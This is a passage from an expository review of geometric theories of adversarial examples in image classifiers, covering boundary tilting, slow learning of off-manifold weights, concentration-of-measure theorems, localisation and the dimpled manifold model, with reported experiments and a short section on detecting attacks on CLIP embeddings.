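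It is harder to tell which type an adversarial example belongs to. The size of the change isn't enough to tell, because the most accurate classifier may lean by any amount, and Tanay and Griffin accept that type 1 examples can be very strong on some problems. For instance, they treat the adversarial examples of the classifier with normalised pixels as type 2, but their definition requires a less tilted classifier with an error of 1.2% or lower, and they didn't produce one.

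They only hypothesised that deep networks belong to type 2, because the changes that fool them look faint and noisy, like those that fool an overfitted linear classifier. But a direction that looks like noise to people could still be predictive. In their 2018 article they added that a neural network's boundary is not flat, so a single angle no longer determines the distance. A curved boundary could even follow the whole manifold closely, as in the dimpled manifold model.

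Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Szegedy's group found in 2013 that networks trained on different examples often misclassify the same altered images. If each network's boundary leaned to accommodate the stray images in its own training set, the boundaries should lean in different directions. In November 2026, Paiton and colleagues still listed the relationship between adversarial directions and overfitting as a question for future work.

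Attempts to observe tilt in deep networks have been indirect. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) measured the angles at which straight paths cross a network's decision boundary. Paths between test images crossed it obliquely, while paths to adversarial examples crossed it closer to a right angle. Most boundaries would produce this pattern, whether or not they tilt. Attacks search for short paths, which meet any boundary nearly at right angles, and the line between two arbitrary images is seldom perpendicular to the boundary it crosses.

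Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used tilting to explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. They conjectured that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient of the loss is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so it would then point along the data manifold. To test whether adversarial examples for robust networks stay closer to the manifold, they trained a generative model on each of three image datasets and measured the distance between adversarial examples and the model's reconstructions of them. The distance was smaller for robust networks, and smaller still when training used a stronger attack. This fits the conjecture, although other theories could predict it too. Kim and colleagues saw the tilt itself disappear only in a toy problem with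 two clouds of points in a plane.

### Low variance can still carry class information

The arctangent formula gives the share of labels that a tilt changes, but not whether the old or new labels are correct. A direction in which the data barely vary can still separate the classes. Suppose the two classes overlap in a strip down the middle of the flat sheet, with one class 0.01 above the sheet and the other 0.01 below. Within the strip, only height distinguishes the classes, even though it hardly varies.

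Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) developed a theory for this kind of data in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. They call the high-variance directions on-manifold and the low-variance ones off-manifold, so by their definition natural data vary slightly off the manifold. They argue that the off-manifold directions carry subtle class information, and that networks are vulnerable because ordinary training fails to learn it.

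The reason lies in gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps down the slope of the loss. In their model, the loss curves more sharply for weights on high-variance directions. The step has to be small enough for those weights, which makes it far too small for the others. If the standard deviations of the data are σ_on and σ_off, the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights grows in proportion to

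(σ_on / σ_off)².

A direction with a hundredth of the spread takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

Training can look finished long before then. If a fraction ν of the data lies where the classes overlap on the manifold, the on-manifold weights alone can bring the loss down to roughly ν·log 2, or about 0.007 for an overlap of 1%. The off-manifold weights may still be far from their best values, leaving the boundary too close to the data. If the classes don't overlap, the on-manifold directions are enough and the problem doesn't arise. Haldar and colleagues proved these results only for linear classifiers, namely logistic regression and two-layer networks without nonlinear units.

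The theory predicts that ordinary networks become more robust if training continues, and that they do so faster with an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), tests both predictions. Small convolutional networks made 1,000 training passes through MNIST or FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, without adversarial examples. One group used Adam, a popular optimiser, and another used Adam with KFAC, which approximates the curvature with little computation.

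The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at nearly 100% for MNIST and 95% for FashionMNIST. Accuracy under attack kept rising long afterwards, and rose much faster with KFAC. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the KFAC networks reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. Mądry's group reported 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network under the same limit. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Adam alone for 4,000 passes reached about 60% under the 8/255 limit. The paper compares this with 0% for ordinary training in earlier work and 47.04% for adversarial training. It has no KFAC result for CIFAR-10 because the researchers had only one graphics processor.

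These numbers are startling, but the attack was too weak to establish them. On CIFAR-10 it took only four steps of 2/255, from one starting point. More seriously, it followed the gradient of the training loss. When a network is extremely confident, that loss and its gradient are practically zero, so the attack has nothing to follow. Kim and colleagues discarded failed attacks from their own measurements for this reason. Longer training makes a network more confident, and a faster optimiser makes it confident sooner, so the reported pattern could appear even if the boundary had not moved. Attacking the difference between class scores instead of the loss would be a better test.

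Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a common mean and spread during training, gained no robustness from the extra passes, which counts somewhat against that explanation. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already found that it cuts robustness by double-digit percentages on five datasets. Haldar and colleagues attribute the effect to such networks tending towards a boundary that is at a similar distance from all the training data, rather than one that makes the smallest distance as large as possible. The digits with normalised pixels suggest that rescaling may also give too much influence to directions in which the data barely vary.

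The theory also offers a reason adversarial training works. Altered images spread the data out in every direction, including off-manifold ones, so gradient descent learns the weights in those off-manifold directions sooner.

Tanay and Griffin would regularise a vulnerable network more strongly, while Haldar and colleagues would train it for longer. In the newer theory, the low-variance directions contain real information about the class, but an ordinary network has not learned to use it properly. Its adversarial directions are therefore still not features, and an attack largely exploits badly set weights. Ignoring the low-variance part of that network's gradient might lose little, but if a network has learned to use the information, ignoring that part would hide some of what it has learned.

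## Concentration of measure: proofs that errors lie close to almost every input

Tanay and Griffin blamed adversarial examples on overfitting, and Haldar and colleagues blamed training that stops too soon. On either account, better training could move the boundary away from the data. In 2018 several groups proposed a more pessimistic explanation. They argued that in a space with enough dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. If a classifier misclassifies such a region, almost every input has an error nearby, however the classifier was designed and trained.

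### How a small step covers most of a sphere

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it is easiest to see on a sphere. If a point is chosen at random on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.045 in 500, so nearly all of the surface of the 500-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, where the first coordinate is zero. The same is true of any other equator, because the choice of axis was arbitrary.

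Now take half of the sphere and add every point within a distance e of it. In three dimensions, with e = 0.1, the enlarged region covers 55% of the surface. In n dimensions it covers at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)e²/2),

which for n = 500 is about 95% at e = 0.1 and 99.997% at e = 0.2.

The result extends to regions of any shape because of the isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions that cover a given share of the sphere, a round cap gains the least area when expanded by a given distance, so a scattered or wrinkled region of the same size comes close to more of the surface. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that this is a fact about measure, not about any particular network.

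### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The data manifold is known exactly, so an attack can stay on it by keeping the point's distance from the centre fixed, which also keeps the correct class the same.

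They proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

A fraction μ of a normal distribution lies more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above the mean. For an error rate μ of 1%, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 2.33.

The formula comes from the case where the errors are farthest from a typical point, which is when they all lie together in one cap. In 500 dimensions, a single coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500. A cap that holds 1% of the surface therefore begins where the coordinate reaches 2.33/√500, or 0.10. A typical point has a coordinate near zero, so it is about 0.10 from the cap. By comparison, when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

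The average distance to the nearest error grows slowly as accuracy improves. To double it to 0.21, the classifier has to cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, yet the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found none. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. For each network, the distance to its errors was close to the theoretical maximum for its error rate. On this dataset, then, training had not put the decision boundary in a particularly bad place, and a network's errors could have been much further away only if it had made fewer of them.

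In one of the three designs, the decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients, one for each axis. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the coefficients ended up outside the range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million fresh points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can find errors by concentrating the length on the axes where the coefficients are worst.

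For interpretability, this is a clear case of a network favoring some directions for no good reason. The two spheres are rotationally symmetric, so each axis carries the same small amount of information about the class. A network that weights some axes more than others has fit a chance feature of its training sample.

Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples on the spheres have no feature that distinguishes them from ordinary errors, because nearly every error is a small step away from a correctly classified point. This matters for anyone hoping to filter out adversarial directions.

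### Theorems that need an error, and theorems that don't

The bound for the two spheres applies only if the classifier makes some errors. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) keeps that condition but extends the argument to any concentrated space. It uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie more than b away from a region holding at least half of the data.

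The proof enlarges the set of errors twice. If the errors make up more than α(b₁) of the data, then more than half of the data lies within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the points further than b₁ from every error would make up at least half of the data, and enlarging that group by b₁ would cover all but at most α(b₁) of the data. Since the errors make up more than α(b₁), the enlarged group would include an error, so some point in the original group would be within b₁ of an error, which is a contradiction. The enlarged set of errors therefore covers more than half of the data, and enlarging it by another b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂).

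In many familiar spaces, including spheres and evenly filled cubes, α(b) shrinks so fast that the required change is only about 1/√n of the data's overall size. For inputs made of independent features, the change can be measured by the number of features altered. With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1%, the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that changing 304 features is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs.

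Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved bounds that apply even to a perfect classifier. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so that the images lie in an n-dimensional unit cube. Let U be the peak density of a class, where U = 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance e, with a probability of at least

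1 − U · exp(−πe²) / (2πe).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a typo in the published theorem's exponent, based on the theorem's proof.

With U = 1 and e = 1, the probability is at least 1 − exp(−π)/(2π), or about 99.3%. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so a change of length 1 is enough for images of any size, even though two random images are about 23 apart at CIFAR-10's size and about 158 apart at ImageNet's.

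The proof starts with the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes. This part fills at least half of the cube, so almost every point in the cube lies within distance e of it. Only the small remaining region is safe, and the share of the class that lies in it is at most U times its volume.

This theorem covers perfect classifiers partly because of how it defines an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues count any altered image that gets a different label from the original's class, even if the change has made it a genuine member of another class. If a classifier agreed with people on every image in the cube, all of its "adversarial examples" would be images that had changed class, and people would see the change too. Mahloujifar and colleagues, by contrast, count an altered input only if the classifier labels it wrongly.

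### Natural images fill almost none of the cube

A class with U = 1 consists of random noise, like television static, and the bound weakens quickly for more orderly images. If a class of CIFAR-10-sized images evenly fills a box whose sides are half as long as the cube's, its density is 2^3072. The bound then gives a probability above zero only for changes longer than about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images.

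Shafahi and colleagues recognized this exception and used it to argue that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of copies, and proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same because U grows just fast enough to offset the extra dimensions. Robust networks matched this result, tolerating changes of twice the length when the sides of the image doubled. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, which must be due to their training. MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values but far more variety.

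To check how far errors could be from real digits, Gilmer and colleagues cut off a region at the far end of the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. The region held 1% of the digits, but the average digit was 6.59 away from it. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone did not force them to be that close. A region cut off along a direction of low variance held 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 away on average. Unlike a sphere, the digits are stretched out in some directions and flat in others, so the distance to the errors depends heavily on which directions the network uses. Boundary tilting could therefore still help explain why the network's errors are so close.

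*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for estimating concentration from samples of images. The estimates implied a limit on robustness far above what the best networks achieved. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) replaced this method's rough search with a more accurate one. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), this strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of existing image classifiers' vulnerability.

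Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. Suppose that a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of the data, even after changes of length ε. Then at least one class must have all but δ of its probability inside a set S with

volume(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. If the classes are equally common, every class has to be packed into a small volume in much the same way.

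A robustly classified point must be at least ε inside its region, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, shrinking a ball's radius by 10% in 500 dimensions leaves about 10⁻²³ of its volume. For most of a class to be robustly classified, most of it has to fit into what remains.

Having each class concentrated in a set of small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same set. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the small sets are also far enough apart. This classifier gives each set's label to every input within ε of that set.

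They illustrated this with a sphere on which one class occupies a cap of radius 0.1 and the other class fills the rest. The first class's points are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 0.1 from the centre of the cap, so their density rises without limit towards the centre. This makes U infinite, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. Yet a hyperplane through the cap's edge separates the classes, and a change of length 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it.

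Pal and colleagues called such data "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. Concentration of measure is a different property, in which almost every point lies close to any region holding a sizeable share of the data, as happens when the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) renamed Pal and colleagues' property "localisation".

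The theory provides no test for whether real classes are both localised and well separated, as *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out.

### Localised classes, but easier attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation and vulnerability on the same images. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
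- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They shrank large originals to several sizes, so the content stayed the same while the number of pixels changed.

To measure localisation, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed

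λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ). For VegSeed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume therefore shrinks at least exponentially with the number of dimensions.

These values have two weaknesses. Fitting the box requires more images than dimensions, and the largest images have 27,648 dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a few hundred or a few thousand originals. These copies may occupy less space than the real class does. A box around the whole VegSeed dataset was also small, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31, so most of the localisation is common to all the classes and doesn't show that they are well separated.

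Even so, the values are far too large for the inevitability bound to survive. A class inside the box has a peak density of at least exp(nλ). Write γ for the mean squared change per pixel value, so that e² = nγ. The bound then becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The lower bound is informative only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. With λ = 0.80, γ has to be at least about 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel value by half of its full range. Real attacks need a γ of roughly 0.0001 or less. For changes that small, the bound is a huge negative number, which every probability exceeds.

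An empty bound does not show that a network is safe, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked networks directly. They tested 192 networks, covering every combination of four network designs, four treatments (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), four image sizes and three datasets. Each network was trained and tested at one size. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change is given as the square root of γ, in units of the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

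| Dataset | Average λ, 32×32 | Average λ, 96×96 | Change needed, 64×64 | Change needed, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

Attacks on larger images needed a smaller change per pixel on all three datasets. On Food-30, this was true at every step up in size for all 16 combinations of design and treatment.

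"Easier" refers to the change per pixel, though. The Euclidean length of the whole change rose on every dataset, for example from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. γ would have fallen 39-fold if the required length had stayed constant, as in the cube bound with a fixed U, and would not have fallen at all if robustness per pixel had stayed constant, as in the proof about enlarged digits. It actually fell about 15-fold for VegSeed, 6-fold for Food-30 and 23-fold for ResynthDB.

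The inevitability theorems can't explain this trend, since their assumptions fail on these images. The linearity hypothesis might, because a larger image gives an attacker more small contributions to add up. Larger photographs also contain real fine detail, which copying pixels doesn't add, and a network may come to rely on it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect was strongest on ResynthDB because telling image generators apart depends on weak cues. They leave open whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the properties of deep networks. Zhao concludes that concentration of measure likely doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

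### The same guarantee for a good classifier and a useless one

The theorems establish only that a nearby error exists. They hold for any classifier, whatever it has learned, so they can't be used to work out what an adversarial direction contains. Even if they applied to photographs, they would not show that adversarial directions are a by-product of having many dimensions, or that interpretability tools can ignore them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats how an attack reaches the error as a separate question, and the answer depends on the particular network. Volume arguments can be more informative when they concern the regions that a trained network assigns to each class, as in the work of Salvatore and colleagues.

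A small example shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Spread the data evenly over a sphere in 500 dimensions, and let the sign of the first coordinate determine the correct class. One classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate and is always right, while another uses the sign of the second and is right half of the time. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives the same guarantee for both: at least 89% of points are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point that the classifier labels differently.

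The shortest change for the accurate classifier is along the first coordinate, which is the only predictive direction, while the shortest change for the useless classifier is along the second.

The accurate classifier's altered points do change class, so many researchers would not call them adversarial examples. That objection does not apply to a third classifier, which adds the two coordinates and answers with the sign of the sum. If a point's first coordinate is 0.03 and its second is 0.01, lowering both by slightly more than 0.02 makes the sum negative and changes the classifier's answer. The first coordinate is still positive, so the correct class is the same, and those researchers would call the altered point an adversarial example. The direction of the change combines, in equal parts, the coordinate that determines the class and one unrelated to it, so a tool that discarded the whole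 direction as an artefact would discard everything the classifier had learned.

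## The dimpled manifold model: boundaries that stay close to the data

In the dimpled manifold model, nearby errors lie almost straight off the data manifold. Volume arguments can establish that an error is nearby, but not its direction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed the model as a replacement for the usual picture of a decision boundary. In that picture, cats and dogs form separate clusters with the boundary halfway between them, so an attacker has to move a cat a long way towards the dogs. In the new picture, the boundary is more like a sheet that lies almost flat against the data manifold, with shallow dimples that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker therefore only has to move an image a short distance off the manifold to cross the boundary.

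The model includes two testable claims. One is that training first brings the boundary close to the manifold and then bends it slightly around the examples. The other is that networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold.

### Why training might produce dimples

Suppose the horizontal sheet of data in three-dimensional space now has many small clusters of both classes scattered over it. An untrained network's boundary has a random height and angle. Suppose it passes well above part of the sheet, and the network assigns everything below the boundary to class B. The network classifies the class B points there correctly but misclassifies every class A point, so training pushes the boundary down at the class A points. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the network misclassifies the class B points instead, so training pushes the boundary up at those points.

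Shamir and colleagues compare this to shaping a thin sheet of metal with many small hammer blows. The metal ends up along the data, dented downwards at the class A clusters and upwards at the class B clusters. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) attributes the process to opposing forces from the two classes. A vertical wall could also separate the clusters, but it would have to wind between them, and passing one cluster on the left can make it harder to get around the next. A sheet can pass below one cluster and above its neighbour without this difficulty.

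A steep gradient keeps the dents shallow. Let h(x) be the height of the boundary above the sheet at position x, and let the network's margin in favour of class A be

s · (z − h(x)),

where z is the height of the input and s is how fast the margin changes with height. Data points have z = 0, so their margin has a size of s·|h(x)|, and a larger s gives the same margin with a shallower dent. Shallow dents are easier to learn because the boundary bends less between neighbours of opposite classes, but the depth of a dent is also the distance an attacker has to travel. Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks can reach a large s because they add up so many inputs, which is also the idea behind the linearity hypothesis.

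The earlier classifier with the margin x + 10z is the special case where s = 10 and h(x) = −x/10. Its boundary tilts the same way everywhere, while a dimpled boundary tilts in different directions near different clusters. *The Dimpled Manifold Model*, a 2022 revision of the paper, also notes that a close-up of the space between two data points shows boundary tilting. But dimples appear because they are an easy way to fit the data, and they don't require overfitting.

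### Small changes that look like noise

The steep gradient explains why adversarial changes are tiny. The model also explains how a network can distinguish real cats from real guacamole, yet a tiny change can make it label a cat image as guacamole or a guacamole image as a cat. All the real images are on the manifold. The network labels a region just below the cats as guacamole, but that region contains no natural images. The distance to the boundary is similar for different cats because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the manifold beneath them.

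Shamir and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the changes look like noise. Moving a cat image towards real images of guacamole would make the cat greener, but a step perpendicular to the manifold has no component in that direction. A random off-manifold vector of length 1 changes each of the n input values by about 1/√n, or 0.0026 for ImageNet.

An appendix to the same paper complicates this explanation. When the attack limits the Euclidean length of the change, the change follows the object's outline and spreads into the area around it. When the attack limits each pixel value separately, it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so it alters the background as much as the object and produces uniform noise. Much of the noisy look comes from how the attack is computed, which makes it poor evidence that a direction leaves the manifold.

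### Tests on manifolds known exactly

Shamir and colleagues first tested the dimpled manifold model on points in the plane z = 0.5 of a unit cube. The network had one hidden layer of 4,000 ReLU units. Its output weights were random and fixed, so training adjusted only the hidden layer. After 200 passes through the data, the gradient at every training point was roughly perpendicular to the plane. The result was the same for points on a line in a two-dimensional square.

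They then generated inputs with 3,072 values from 128 random numbers, using a linear formula, a trigonometric one or a polynomial one. The classes were the two sides of a flat cut through the 128-dimensional space. For each trained network, they divided the length of a one-step adversarial change by the length of its on-manifold part. A random vector has on average 1/n of its squared length in each of n perpendicular directions, so for a manifold of k dimensions this ratio is about

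√(n/k) = √(3072/128) ≈ 4.9.

The measured ratio was 32.8 for the trigonometric data and 18.1 for the polynomial data. Less than 0.5% of the change's squared length was on the manifold, compared with about 4% for a random vector, so these networks were far more sensitive off the manifold than chance would explain. Since all the data lie on the manifold, the off-manifold part of the change does not help predict the class, at least locally.

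For the linear data, however, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this, because dimples offer no advantage when the manifold is flat and a flat boundary already separates the classes. A later proof shows that when data are confined to a flat subspace, weights left over from random initialisation can also cause off-manifold gradients.

### How the boundary moves during training

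To check the order of events on real images, Shamir and colleagues trained a network to separate the odd-numbered CIFAR-10 classes from the even-numbered ones. After each pass through the data, they measured the average distance from 100 images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first passes and then stayed roughly constant, which fits the two phases because shallow dimples should have little effect on it.

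*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) had already reported similar measurements, which fit the model only in part. The team used the DeepFool attack to estimate the distance to the boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images of clothing. Before training, the boundary was already very close to the images, as the proofs about random networks would suggest. The distance jumped during the first pass through the training data, then shrank and never returned to that peak. Shamir and colleagues measured at the end of each pass, so they could have missed such a jump.

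The boundary's later movement towards the data supports the claim that training draws it there. But in this experiment the distance kept falling noticeably in the late passes, so there was no clear point at which the boundary stopped approaching the data and began to dimple.

Mickisch and colleagues also found evidence that overfitting isn't the cause. The boundary moved closer to the data while test error was still falling, and it was no closer to training images than to test images. Adversarial training of the same network kept the boundary much further away, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the result either.

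### On-manifold and off-manifold attacks on natural images

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. The researchers encoded an image, changed each number in the code slightly, and decoded the results. The differences between these results and the unaltered reconstruction span a flat space, which they used to approximate the manifold near that image.

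The MNIST code had 16 numbers. The other two autoencoders were trained on only two classes each: planes and cars for CIFAR-10, with a code of 128 numbers, and goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet, with a code of 3,584. The researchers then ran three versions of Mądry's repeated attack with a Euclidean limit: one free to move in any direction, one with every step projected onto the local manifold, and one with every step projected off it. The table gives the average length of the change needed to alter the network's answer. The last column gives the ratio we would expect if the gradient pointed in a random direction.

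| Dataset | Unconstrained | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unconstrained | Ratio for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attacker who has to leave the manifold needs a change barely longer than an unrestricted attacker does, while one who has to stay on it needs a change about four to six times as long. The on-manifold changes were often recognisable on the smaller images. One added a circle to the top of a 7 to make a 9, and another coloured a plane and shortened its wings to make a bird. The off-manifold changes looked like faint noise around the object. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to see clearly.

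These results show that the networks respond strongly to directions off the approximate manifold, but they are much weaker evidence that training made those directions especially steep. Between 96% and 98% of the dimensions are off the manifold, so a gradient that ignored the manifold would also point mostly away from it. Only CIFAR-10 has a higher ratio than a random gradient would give. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were more sensitive to the average on-manifold direction than to the average off-manifold one. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this happens on MNIST because even a linear classifier can do the task.

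A second experiment split ordinary adversarial changes into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The on-manifold part by itself produced 8% of the change in the margin on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. This adds little to the first experiment. If the score is nearly linear and the attack follows its gradient, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The on-manifold part made up about 7%, 3% and 3% of the squared length on the same three datasets.

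### What an autoencoder leaves out

A short code can't preserve every detail of an image, and this method treats whatever the decoder can't reproduce as off-manifold. If the code loses details that help identify the class, such as fur, feathers or fine edges, the method will label a predictive direction "off-manifold".

The autoencoder loses a lot of image detail. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet. This is about 26 times the length of an adversarial change on CIFAR-10 and about 260 times on ImageNet. The paper also reports mean squared errors, which would imply much smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even these are larger than the adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though not on MNIST. An adversarial change could therefore consist of real image detail that the autoencoder has lost.

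More dimensions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that one class has about 20 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 code has 128, but these may still miss some directions along which real images vary. The revised paper acknowledges that the autoencoder's dimensions may be a subset or a superset of the real ones.

This objection doesn't apply to the synthetic data or to the generated letters of Stutz and colleagues, because the researchers knew those manifolds exactly. The attacks still left the manifolds at nearly right angles, except on the linear data. The artefact reading is therefore well supported for artificial data but uncertain for photographs.

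Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model in a June 2021 video, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead, in which networks stretch real features. Suppose a fine texture has a contrast of +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other. A network can multiply the contrast by 100 so that it counts as much as larger visible differences. The boundary then lies halfway between two well-separated classes in the stretched space, but a change of just over 0.01 in pixel space crosses it. An autoencoder that drops the texture would classify this change as off-manifold, and the gradient along it would be steep, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. But the direction would still be a real feature, though a non-robust one, because the texture predicts the class of natural images.

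The revised paper doesn't cite the video, but an appendix compares the model with the theory that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. It calls the two theories "complementary rather than contradictory" and associates off-manifold dimensions with non-robust features. But it describes non-robust features as "non-indicative", whereas the rival theory requires them to predict the class. The two accounts can't both be right about the same direction, because a direction along which natural images vary with class isn't strictly off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of why networks can learn from adversarial images with wrong labels, a result that supporters of the feature theory count in its favour.

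### Embeddings that leave the region of clean data

Newer evidence comes from vision-language models, which represent images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models, including two versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The embeddings of clean images vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. In the convolutional version of CLIP, the embeddings of adversarial images had more of their length in the directions where clean embeddings vary little. They were also harder to reconstruct from the ten directions in which clean embeddings vary most.

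GeoDetect uses this to detect attacks. One of its scores is the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean embeddings. In the convolutional CLIP, this score was higher for an adversarial image than for a clean one at least 99.6% of the time on five classification datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

This resembles the off-manifold steps of the dimpled manifold model, but GeoDetect measures embeddings instead of pixels. The attacks also targeted the embedding itself, so they were designed to produce some displacement. The embeddings moved along the most-used directions too. Among the first 20 directions, the distributions of clean and adversarial images differed most clearly along these. A direction that clean embeddings rarely use could still carry class information, as the texture example shows for pixels.

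Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to keep the detection score low. Against these attackers, adversarial images for the convolutional CLIP had a higher nearest-neighbour score than clean ones only 68% of the time on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, down from almost 100%. This suggests that attacks on these models don't have to move images so far from the clean data.

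### Standard networks and a partial exception for robust ones

Of the geometric theories, the dimpled manifold model gives the clearest reason to think that a standard network's adversarial directions are artefacts. The network uses height above the manifold, but height predicts nothing about natural images, and changing it doesn't change an image's meaning to people. If the model is right, an interpretability tool could drop the off-manifold part of a gradient without losing anything the network has learned about pandas. The tool would need a better estimate of the manifold than these autoencoders provide, or it might also drop real detail.

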